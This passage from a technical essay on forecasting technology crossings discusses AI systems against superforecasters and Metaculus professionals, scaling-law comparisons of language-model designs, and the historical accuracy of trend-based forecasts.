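Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected within days. In *Not So Fast*, it argued that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with a snapshot of human forecasters from July 2024. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. A basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16 superforecasters on each question.

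The complaint about teamwork is only partly right, because the superforecasters could share forecasts and reasoning for about half of the nine days. The complaint about the date is stronger, because human forecasters now use AI too. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. If today's superforecasters gained 24 percent, their score would fall from 0.081 to about 0.062, and models improving by 0.016 a year would need another 15 months to reach it. A gain that large is probably too much to expect from people who were already so accurate, but the human trend line may still depend on the AI one, much as Stockfish's depended on Leela's.

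Because the baseline is frozen, the institute also has to compare forecasters who answered different questions. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the institute could compare them only through models that shared questions with both. It acknowledges that this link becomes less reliable with time. One possible source of error is that the superforecasters' market questions were of a kind on which it is easier to beat the market. Dominus tested this by correcting for the mix of questions, which raised the superforecasters' margin over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

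Changes in the metric caused a stranger problem. In March 2026 the institute replaced the Brier score on its leaderboard with the *Brier Index*, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with accuracy:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

For market questions, the adjusted score is a forecaster's average squared error minus the market's, and C is the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' adjusted score is fixed at −0.0173. In April, C was about 0.056, which gave them an index of 80.3. By August, harder questions in the pool had raised C to 0.077 and lowered their index to 75.6. Their published index therefore fell almost five points in four months, although they made no new forecasts. This doesn't affect rankings on any one day, but a trend line through an AI developer's index scores from different months would understate how fast it is improving.

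The remedy is to collect new human forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December. Until it does, the human baseline on ForecastBench comes from forecasts collected over nine days in 2024.

### Lucky winners and copied prices

One respondent to the February survey predicted that with enough entries, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The same problem arose with the thirteen successors to the hard disk, and ForecastBench has far more entries. Dominus tested 527 of them against the market prices that the benchmark supplies with its questions. He found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and that none did significantly better once he allowed for the number of tests.

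Without that allowance, two entries beat the price: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that it is fair to leave these two p-values uncorrected because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had come top on what were probably many of the same questions. Dominus also estimates that about two entries would have done this well by luck alone.

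Luck is a less plausible explanation for overall parity, since systems from three companies came close to the superforecasters at about the same time. But the three results are not independent, because if the superforecasters happened to do badly on their few questions in 2024, every AI system looks better by comparison.

The market prices included in prompts are another reason for doubt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Copying affected the projection as well as the scores, because a model that copies can become about as accurate as the market but no better, so a trend line through such models will flatten at the market's level. Models without prices or other outside help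 were improving on market questions by 0.036 a year, more than twice the rate in the projection, although they started from much further behind.

Copying market prices does not explain the July 2026 result, in which Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the Brier Index and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Dominus calculates that an entry repeating the price it was shown, which is ten days old when forecasts are due, would score 70.9. An entry that could copy the newest price would score 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36 percent was "about right". The system and the superforecasters therefore both improved on the market's estimate, by similar amounts.

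Ordinary models get most of their forecasting skill from the price. The institute runs its own simple entries twice on the same questions, once with prices and once without. Their median score was 51.5 without prices, barely better than always answering 50 percent. With prices it was 68.1, still lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test covers one narrow subject, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result. But it addresses a weakness of ForecastBench, some of whose market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, require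 little judgment about unprecedented events.

### A different kind of challenger

The models behind the October 2025 trend line worked from simple prompts and had no access to news. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The system that crossed the line was therefore a different kind of challenger from the models used to draw it, as also happened when Leela's programmers moved to larger networks.

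In Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, the five best purpose-built bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Such additions therefore put the bots roughly 6 to 12 months ahead of plain models, which Metaculus summarizes as about nine months. If that lead carried over to ForecastBench, plain models would match the superforecasters around April 2027, about five months after the central date instead of four months before it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates a lag of only about six months and expects plain models to catch up around the end of 2026, close to the original forecast.

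Bastani and colleagues opened their main leaderboard to purpose-built systems in the post that contained the forecast, and wrote that more elaborate methods would probably do better than the models they had tested. But they did not say which kind of system would be used to score the forecast.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Each season, ten of its professional forecasters answer about 100 new questions that bots also answer, so the human trend line is up to date. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten members of its bot team by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison.

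For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did. The first five results are from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and the last is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

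| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The interval for summer 2026 is a calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935.

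A forecaster who extended this series in the second half of 2025 would have been badly wrong. A straight line through the first four results has the bots falling further behind by 14 points a year, so they never overtake the professionals, and their predicted score for spring 2026 is about −31. Metaculus observed that the intervals were wide enough that the bots' true score could have been −15 all along, but a flat line at −15 would still have missed the spring result by almost as much as the professionals' whole lead. Metaculus ran no comparison of bots and professionals between June 2025 and January 2026, so the series has no points for the period when the bots did most of their catching up.

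ForecastBench gave a much better forecast, made at the same time, probably because its trend covered two and a half years of model releases and had hundreds of questions in every round. The Metaculus series covered one year, and chance differences between its sets of about 100 questions were large enough to hide the models' improvement.

Metaculus also plots the scores of plain models by release date, which gives a smoother trend. In May 2026 the best of them trailed the professionals by about 16 points and, if the trend continued in a straight line, would catch up around June 2027. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander extended the same chart's line to that month in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, then added nine months of progress to allow for purpose-built systems. This gave about 31 points for the best AI systems and 36 for the professionals. At 0.9 points a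 month, the AI systems would close the gap in about six months, reaching parity in January 2027. Alexander warned that the nine-month allowance was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too small.

The bot team had by then nearly caught up with the professionals. The spring tournament ended in April 2026, but Metaculus did not publish the result until September, so Alexander's forecast could not include the most relevant data point. In the summer the professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 in April–June 2025.

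The summer gap is the smallest so far, but the spring result is better evidence of equality. The summer interval is nearly twice as wide as spring's because the results varied more from question to question. If a forecaster had decided beforehand that differences of up to 5 points don't matter, the spring result would have narrowly met that standard, but the summer result would not. The change in the gap between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

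Comparing individuals gives a later crossing than comparing teams. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and in the summer four did. Alexander's forecast concerned the best individual systems, which is closer to the comparison of individuals, so January 2027 may still turn out to be about right. The choice of bots matters even more. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, roughly the same as the ten best in 2024.

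Open contests have moved in the same direction. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and a bot came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer edition and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that makes such bots, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thought they were close. A single cup has only about fifty questions, so the order at the top depends a good deal on luck.

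None of these lines can stay straight for long after the crossing. At 0.016 a year, the ForecastBench trend would go from the superforecasters' 0.081 to a perfect score of zero by the end of 2031, which would require AI systems to predict every outcome with certainty. Some events are unpredictable for anyone, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, think most of it does, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, the AI line will flatten close to the human one, and the gaps in further seasons will still be too small to distinguish from zero.

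## Language-model designs: crossings in computing power instead of time

Researchers comparing two designs of AI model can fill gaps like the one in the Metaculus series by producing the missing data themselves. They train each design at many sizes on the same data, give every model the same test, and plot its error against the computing power used to train it. This provides many data points for the new design before anyone has built it at full size, and it avoids the mismatched test sets that made the early translation scores so hard to use. The forecaster first estimates how large a training run must be for the new design to have the lower error, then estimates when someone will be able to pay for that run.

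### Where two power laws meet

The usual curve for such results is a power law,

error = A·C^(−α)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, A is the error at one unit of C, and the exponent α sets how fast the error falls. With both axes on logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. Writing A_I and α_I for the incumbent and A_C and α_C for the challenger, the lines meet at

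C* = (A_C / A_I)^(1/(α_C − α_I))

This is the earlier formula for straight trend lines with ln C in place of time, so Fieller's method gives limits for ln C*.

Suppose the challenger's error is 50 percent higher in a run using one unit of computing power. If its exponent is larger by 0.02, the lines cross at about 6 × 10⁸ units. If the difference is 0.03, they cross at about 7 × 10⁵ units, roughly 860 times less computing power. A smaller starting gap also lowers the crossing point. If the challenger's error starts 40 percent higher instead of 50, and the exponent difference is 0.02, the lines cross at about 2 × 10⁷ units, roughly a thirtieth of the original figure.

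### What an error floor changes

Some error usually remains however large the run. Researchers score a language model by its *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual word or piece of a word. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss levels off at a floor E:

error = E + A·C^(−α)

If both designs have the same floor, the forecaster can subtract it and use the formula above. If the floors differ, the design with the lower floor has the lower loss with enough computing power, whatever the exponents are, and the curves can cross twice.

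*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods for training models that connect images with text. The older method, CLIP, teaches a model to match images with their captions. The newer one, MaMMUT, also teaches it to write the captions. The team trained 15 configurations, from about 60 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on between 1.28 million and 3.07 billion image–caption pairs. The main test was how often a model misclassified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, without having trained on its labels.

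CLIP did better than MaMMUT in small runs but worse in large ones. The curves crossed between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations on each of three training datasets. The fitted exponents were almost equal, 0.227 for CLIP and 0.233 for MaMMUT, so the crossing depended mainly on the floors, which were 0.111 for CLIP and 0.076 for MaMMUT. Without the floors, the formula with the same values of A and α gives a crossing above 10²⁸ operations, which is at least a hundred million times too high.

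The floors were poorly determined. When Nezhurina and colleagues kept the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) constant, the crossing stayed in the same range, but CLIP now had the lower floor, at 0.121 compared with 0.198 for MaMMUT. Extending those curves produces a second crossing near 10²² operations, where CLIP retakes the lead. There is little reason to believe this second crossing, which is at several times the computing power of the study's largest run. Estimating a floor from runs that are still well above it is as unreliable as estimating the ceiling of an S-curve from its early points.

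The team had runs on both sides of the first crossing, so they measured it rather than forecasting it. To test how well the curves extrapolated, they fitted them to runs below 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations and predicted the results of six larger ones. Four of the six did better than their 95 percent intervals, by less than one percentage point. The team then trained a MaMMUT model with about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, at least 25 times as many as at the crossing. It classified 80.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 79.2 percent for another team's CLIP model trained with a similar amount of computing. MaMMUT's lead was 1.1 points, less than the 2.4 points predicted from the curves. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repetition, since the model was trained on each image about nine times and they had based the prediction on mostly fresh images.

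Changing the task moved the crossing much further than changing the dataset did. When the team fine-tuned the models to label every part of a photograph, MaMMUT took the lead at about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundredth of the number it needed to lead at classifying whole photographs.

### Diffusion models and scarce text

Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each word from the words before it. A *masked diffusion* model learns to fill in words hidden at random anywhere in a passage. When text is plentiful, diffusion models need more computing power to reach the same loss, up to 16 times as much in early comparisons. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when a developer runs out of new text and has to train on the same text repeatedly.

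They trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique *tokens* (words or pieces of words), for up to 800 passes. Their fitted curves give repeated text less and less value. With U unique tokens and n passes, the effective amount of text is

U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(n−1)/R))

where R measures how many repetitions remain useful. R was about 31 for the autoregressive models and about 500 for the diffusion models. However long the training, repetition can therefore make the text worth at most about 32 times its original amount to an autoregressive model, but about 500 times to a diffusion model. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, with nearly 30 times as much computing power.

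The computing power at which the crossing occurs is proportional to U^2.174, where U is the amount of unique text, so doubling the text multiplies the computing power needed by 4.5. The table applies this fitted law to several amounts of text.

| Unique tokens | Predicted crossing, operations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | used in the fit |
| 100 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | used in the fit |
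| 500 million | 1.6 × 10²¹ | one diffusion run of about 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 billion | 7.0 × 10²¹ | another team's runs of about 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | none |

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the 500-million-token case by training a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters for 130 passes over the data. The run used about 60 percent of the computation predicted for the crossing, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and the model already beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks. However, the law predicts loss, not benchmark scores, and a single run cannot locate a crossing.

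*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for a billion tokens. With one billion parameters and 96 passes over the data, the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one before training ended, at less than a twelfth of the computing power the law predicts. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the models were compared, since Ni and colleagues used models of equal size and judged them partly by benchmarks. They found that the crossing came earlier for larger models and later for better text. With much more than 1.5 billion unique tokens, it had not happened by the end of their runs.

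### Retuning the incumbent

Both teams took their training settings from earlier work on autoregressive models, and both thought that this put diffusion at a disadvantage. One of those settings was *weight decay*, which keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages it from memorising its training text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens, first with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and then with a much stronger one. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

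| Design | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion clearly outperformed the autoregressive model with the usual setting, as the earlier teams had reported. With the strong setting, both designs improved and the autoregressive model was slightly ahead. The reported loss of a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true loss, so Xu and colleagues call the two designs comparable. They found the same result at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

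The earlier teams had tried to improve the autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues hid some of the input words and randomly switched off some of the connections between words, but neither helped. Even with 200 models, the wrong weight decay gives the wrong crossing, and the scatter around the fitted curves does not reveal the error. The new comparison may not settle the question either, because its diffusion models used a weight decay tuned for the autoregressive models and default values for their other settings.

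### A lead that shrank with size

Newer optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters, were ahead of the incumbent, AdamW, in small runs but seemed to lose their advantage in larger ones. Their developers had claimed that they trained models up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned AdamW and ten challengers. The best challengers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A straight line through those two results on logarithmic scales puts the challengers level with AdamW at about 3 billion parameters.

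Much of the claimed advantage had come from a weak baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times within a single run as the learning rate falls, so comparing half-trained models may lead someone to choose the wrong optimizer.

The decline may be partly an effect of tuning. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much computing power, so Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings from smaller models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) examined Muon, one of the leading challengers. It showed that some published rules for adjusting Muon's learning rate miss the best value as models grow, and reported steady gains with the right rule. *On the Optimizer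 Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can change the measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, enough to account for most or all of the fall from 1.4 to 1.1, though it still considers a real decline likely. The projected crossing at 3 billion parameters therefore deserves little confidence, although the experiments behind it were unusually careful.

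### Nearly parallel lines

For many pairs of designs, the exponents are too similar to predict a crossing. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares the standard design, the transformer, with a *recurrent* network and a hybrid of the two. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, whereas a recurrent network carries forward a fixed-size summary of them. The hybrid has three recurrent layers for each transformer layer. The researchers trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of text at each size.

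Even with 35 results for each design, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. At 10²² operations, the projected loss was 0.042 lower for the hybrid than for the transformer, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The fitted curves predicted the loss of two finished models with 7 billion parameters to within 0.3 percent, and that of a transformer with 32 billion to within 1.7 percent. An error of 1.7 percent is about 0.034 in loss, nearly as much as the hybrid's projected lead. The curves also imply a crossing between the purely recurrent network and the transformer. The recurrent network needs about a fifth more text than the transformer at 1 billion parameters and about 40 percent less at 70 billion, but the estimate for 70 billion is extrapolated from models no more than a seventieth of that size.

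To get narrower intervals, the researchers also fitted all three designs with the same exponents. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) recommends this for comparing optimizers because separate fits are unstable. Sharing exponents gives a steadier estimate of the gap between two lines, but it also makes them parallel, so the fit can't show a crossing even if there is one, unless the floors differ.

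The formula chosen for the curve is another source of error. *Skaling* (2026) describes a test that predicted 112 training runs from runs that used less computing power. The most common formula was off by about 2.3 percent on average and a new one by 0.6 percent. An error of 2 percent is enough to reverse the predicted order of two designs as close as the transformer and the hybrid.

Diffusion models trained on fresh text also seem to follow lines parallel to the autoregressive one. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026), the loss of several kinds of diffusion model fell at about the same rate as that of autoregressive models, but the diffusion models needed 14 to 27 times as much computing power throughout to reach the same loss. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that diffusion could overtake at very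 large scale because its fitted floor is lower. As with CLIP and MaMMUT, the evidence for this crossing is weak because it depends on a fitted floor.

Some designs seem to change the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer's saving in computing power over the LSTM, an older recurrent design, grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss got lower. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues started training with a shallower transformer and added layers partway through. This method's saving in computing power rose from 1.30-fold at 10¹⁸ operations to 1.55-fold at 10²⁰. They then trained a model with eight times as much computing power as the largest run in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. For a related design, reusing the standard transformer's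 settings removed the improvement in the exponent, so a forecaster who relied on those settings would have seen parallel lines.

### From computing power to a date

If the largest affordable training run today uses C₀ operations and that amount grows by a factor G each year, the wait until a crossing at C* is

t = ln(C*/C₀) / ln G

Chen and colleagues give 10²⁵ operations as the budget of a modern training run. If budgets grow fourfold a year and the diffusion law is accurate, a developer with a trillion unique tokens would reach the crossing at 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 5.6 years. The wait would be 7.1 years with threefold growth and 4.8 years with fivefold growth. It equals the logarithm of the required increase in budget divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If the errors in these two logarithms are small and independent, the relative error in the wait is the square root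 of the sum of their squared relative errors, so a 20 percent error in each gives about 28 percent in the wait.

Errors in C* matter less than they seem to because computing budgets grow quickly. If budgets grow fourfold a year, lowering the exponent in the diffusion law from 2.174 to 2.0, with the line still passing through the middle of the data, reduces the crossing almost sixfold but brings the date forward by only about 15 months. The 860-fold difference in the opening example corresponds to 4.9 years at that growth rate and 9.8 years if budgets only double each year. For parallel lines, the formula gives a permanent delay, so a design that needs 16 times as much computing power stays two years behind when budgets grow fourfold a year.

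The date also depends on whose budget the forecaster uses. A laboratory with a hundredth of the leader's computing power reaches the same crossing 3.3 years later. And the crossing can move while everyone waits. If the developer's stock of unique text grows by a factor H each year, the gap closes at a rate of

ln G − 2.174·ln H

If the text grows by 20 percent a year, the wait for the trillion-token crossing rises from 5.6 to 7.8 years. If the text doubled every year, the computing power needed to reach the crossing would grow by a factor of 4.5 a year, and budgets growing fourfold a year would fall further behind.

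None of these calculations allows for new methods. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a gap substantially smaller than the 16-fold figure researchers had quoted since the first comparison, which would bring any crossing on fresh text closer. Techniques such as adding layers during training could move it further away by reducing the computing power needed to train autoregressive models. Controlled experiments can compare only the versions of each design that exist at the time, and both could change during a wait of five or six years.

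## How such forecasts fare across many technologies

Most projected crossings between language-model designs are still years away, so we have to judge the accuracy of such forecasts from the older cases. The table lists the main forecasts and hindcasts for those cases. "Early" means the predicted date came before the actual one.

| Forecast | Data on the challenger | Predicted crossing | Actual crossing | Error | Main cause |
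|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, from 2013 | 33 yearly price changes | 2024 | 2020–2023 | 1–4 years late | Prices fell faster than their long-run trend |
| Solar panels, from 2013, short record | 5 yearly price changes | 2016 | 2022 or 2023 | 6–7 years early | The record covered a price collapse |
| Electric-car range, 1997 | Rough range and growth rate | 2015 | 2018 | 3 years early | Starting range too high, partly offset by faster growth |
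| Electric-car range, refit with data to 2015 | 50 cars | about 2030 | 2018 | 12 years late | New long-range models |
| Alternatives to hard disks, 2009 | 13 challengers | none by 2020 | none by 2020 | correct | A large starting gap hid errors in both trends |
| Syntax-based translation, 2014 | 2 scores | 2017 or 2018 | 2015 | 2–3 years late | One unusually large gain |
| Neural translation, 2015 | 1 score, assumed slope | 2021 | 2016 | 5 years late | New training methods |
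| Leela, April 2018 | 2 ratings | June 2018 | May 2019 | 11 months early | Progress slowed |
| Leela, June 2018 | 3 ratings | August 2018 | May 2019 | 9 months early | Progress slowed |
| Learned weather models, August 2020 | 2 scores | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 months early | Progress slowed |
| AI against superforecasters, October 2025 | 2½ years of model releases | November 2026 | July 2026 | 4 months late | A more elaborate kind of AI system |
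| Bots against Metaculus professionals, late 2025 | 4 seasonal scores | never | near parity in spring 2026 | missed | Noise in small sets of questions |

Five of the ten wrong dates were early and five were late, so shifting them all by a fixed amount would not have corrected them. Most of the early forecasts extended the trend from a burst of progress, such as Leela's first weeks or the steep fall in solar prices. Most of the late ones used data that ended just before a new design arrived. At the time, the data did not show whether a burst was about to end or a new design was about to appear.

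The forecasts looked between five weeks and eighteen years ahead, so it is fairer to judge them by the ratio between the actual and predicted waits. The two typically differed by a factor of about three. Only three forecasts came within a factor of two: Christensen's (partly by luck), the solar forecast with the long record, and the forecast of when AI would overtake superforecasters. The last two followed the Vanstons' rule of extending a trend by no more than half its length, but so did the refit for electric cars, which used forty years of data and was wrong by a factor of five.

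Ten dates from six fields, several of them for the same crossing, are too few to show how well the method works. Larger samples exist, but most test forecasts of performance or cost, not of crossings.

### Progress in jumps

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that the performance of 14 technologies in four markets tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. Some rivals' performance curves crossed more than once and others never crossed. These results did not fit the textbook picture, in which a new technology follows a single S-curve that starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends above it.

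In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets, from lighting to car batteries. In one of their examples, LCD monitors first overtook the older cathode-ray monitors in screen resolution in 1996. The cathode-ray monitors regained the lead for a few years, then lost it decisively in 2001, so a forecast of either year could have been called correct.

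The 2012 study also introduced a "step and wait" model, which predicts the size of the next jump and the time until it comes. In its simplest form, the expected wait is

next wait = K·(B + S) / (K·n + A)

where n is the number of waits the technology has already had and S is their total length. The constants K, A and B come from the histories of all the technologies together. For a technology with no past waits, the formula gives the pooled average, K·B/A. As n grows, the result approaches the technology's own average, S/n. A similar formula gives the size of the jump. This is a sensible way to treat a challenger with only one or two results, because it borrows from other technologies without assuming that they are all alike.

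Sood and colleagues held back each technology's data from 2005 to 2009, the last five years, and compared several methods. They worked in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.20 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.45 by a factor of about 1.6.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 |
| No change from the last result | 0.24 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 |
| Bass curve (another S-curve) | 0.28 |
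| Gompertz curve (another S-curve) | 0.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

Assuming that nothing would improve gave more accurate forecasts than any smooth curve. The step-and-wait model was more accurate still, and its error fell to 0.13 when it also used information such as a technology's age and number of rivals. Even then, another method gave a smaller error for 15 of the 25 technologies.

"No change" did so well largely because five years is a short time for these technologies. The model estimates that the typical technology improved in jumps of about 0.52, roughly 4.5 years apart. A single jump of that size halfway through the test period would make "no change" wrong by 0.26 on average, close to its actual error of 0.24. The assumption becomes useless over longer periods, because the typical technology improved by about 0.15 a year on the log scale, or about twentyfold in twenty years.

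The way Sood and colleagues collected the data also favours flat forecasts. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, so the resulting line has many level stretches. An average over all products would probably climb more smoothly as makers copied each advance.

### A line through a staircase

Suppose the laboratory lamp's record doubles every four years in a single jump. It reaches 25 lumens per watt in year 0, 50 in year 4 and 100 in year 8. If the ordinary lamp stays at 90, the laboratory lamp overtakes it in year 8.

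A forecaster who fits a line to the latest three yearly results gets very different answers depending on the year. In year 1 the three results include a jump, and the line reaches 90 during year 4. In year 3 all three results are 25, so the line is flat and the forecast is that the lamps never cross. Because the three results are identical, the usual error bar would be zero, and the forecaster would be completely confident in the wrong answer. Fitting five results gives a forecast crossing in year 7 for a forecaster working in year 1, and in year 11 for one working in year 3. These forecasts are much better because five results always include at least one jump.

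Real jumps are less regular. If they are equally likely to come at any moment, with an average wait of w years, the time until the nth jump has

average = n·w and standard deviation = w·√n

In year 0 the lamp is two jumps away from crossing, which is expected to take 8 years, with a standard deviation of 5.7 years. Measuring the lamp more precisely would not reduce that spread, because the uncertainty is about when someone will make the next advance.

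### Comparisons of forecasting methods

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* searched for studies that tested trend extrapolation on data held back from the fit. It found 5,498 articles. The reviewers read 327 in full and kept 25, because the others did not describe their methods and data clearly enough or lacked such a test. The review does not describe any method as generally accepted as the best.

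The 25 studies reached different conclusions about which forecasting method works best. Even within one study of two welding technologies, a different method performed best for each. Researchers who introduced their own model usually reported that it beat the alternatives, so the published results may partly reflect what people chose to publish. Some tests also used very little data. One team fitted curves to four yearly values for the efficiency of organic light-emitting diodes and tested them on the next four.

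One study in the review, by Meng and colleagues (2021), compared trend-based forecasts with expert opinion on the costs of six energy technologies. The trend-based forecasts were closer overall, but both approaches predicted slower falls in cost than occurred, the opposite of the error in the chess and weather cases. Another study used 27 battle tanks from 1941 to 1978 to predict the release years of 11 later ones from their specifications, and its predictions were off by 3.3 years on average. None of the 25 studies, as *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes them, measured the accuracy of a forecast of when one technology would overtake another.

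S-curves can fail in a way that particularly matters for forecasting crossings. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared them with ARIMA, a standard method that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors. The study used monthly counts of new papers in 148 research fields, which measure activity rather than performance. It fitted each method to the first third or first two-thirds of a field's history and then predicted the next three years.

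| Method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 36% | 985% |
| ARIMA | 38% | 50% |

In a typical field, S-curves and ARIMA forecast about equally well, but in a few young fields the S-curve was wildly wrong. An S-curve has to contain a period of rapid growth, and if none has happened yet, the fitting procedure can place it just after the last data point. Glavackij and colleagues therefore recommend ARIMA as the simple choice. In the smaller set of fields where they also tested a neural network, S-curves did slightly better than ARIMA once two-thirds of the history was available.

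Someone searching for promising challengers would be drawn to the worst of these forecasts, because a false growth spurt makes a new method look as if it will soon overtake the old one. The early S-curve for Leela was wrong in the other direction, because its ceiling was far too low.

### Production instead of time

A forecaster can also plot the trend against cumulative production instead of time. Lafond and colleagues compared the two approaches in hindcasts for 51 products and technologies. They assumed that future production was already known, which gave the production-based forecasts a considerable advantage. Those forecasts were still only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to score.

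The reason is that cumulative production usually grows very steadily. If production grows at a log rate of g a year with random yearly variation, then approximately

volatility of cumulative production = volatility of production × √tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for small values nearly equals the value itself. At g = 0.10 the cumulative total is less than a quarter as volatile as yearly production, so it rises almost like a clock. For solar panels, the production-based forecast had log prices falling by 0.1209 a year and the time-based one by 0.1213.

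The choice of axis matters more if someone deliberately changes production, for example if a government subsidises a challenger. Such a change alters the forecast only if the trend line is based on production rather than time. The altered forecast is justified only if production causes costs to fall, which Lafond and colleagues say nobody has established. They also warn that their sample is strongly biased because it comes from experience curves that other researchers had chosen to publish.

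### Two crossings studied afterwards

Benson and Magee (2018) examined crossings directly in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*. They compared how many albums or video clips a dollar would deliver over the internet and by post. For a 60-minute album, the internet overtook a mailed CD in 1998, a year before its share of music distribution passed 1 percent. For a five-minute video clip, the internet overtook the post in 2002, a year after its share of video had passed 1 percent.

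These dates depend heavily on what the customer wants delivered. Posting a disc costs the same whether it holds one song or twenty, but a three-minute song needs only a twentieth of an album's data. For single songs the internet was therefore already cheaper in 1992. In general, changing the size of the item moves the crossing by

ln(ratio of sizes) / closing rate

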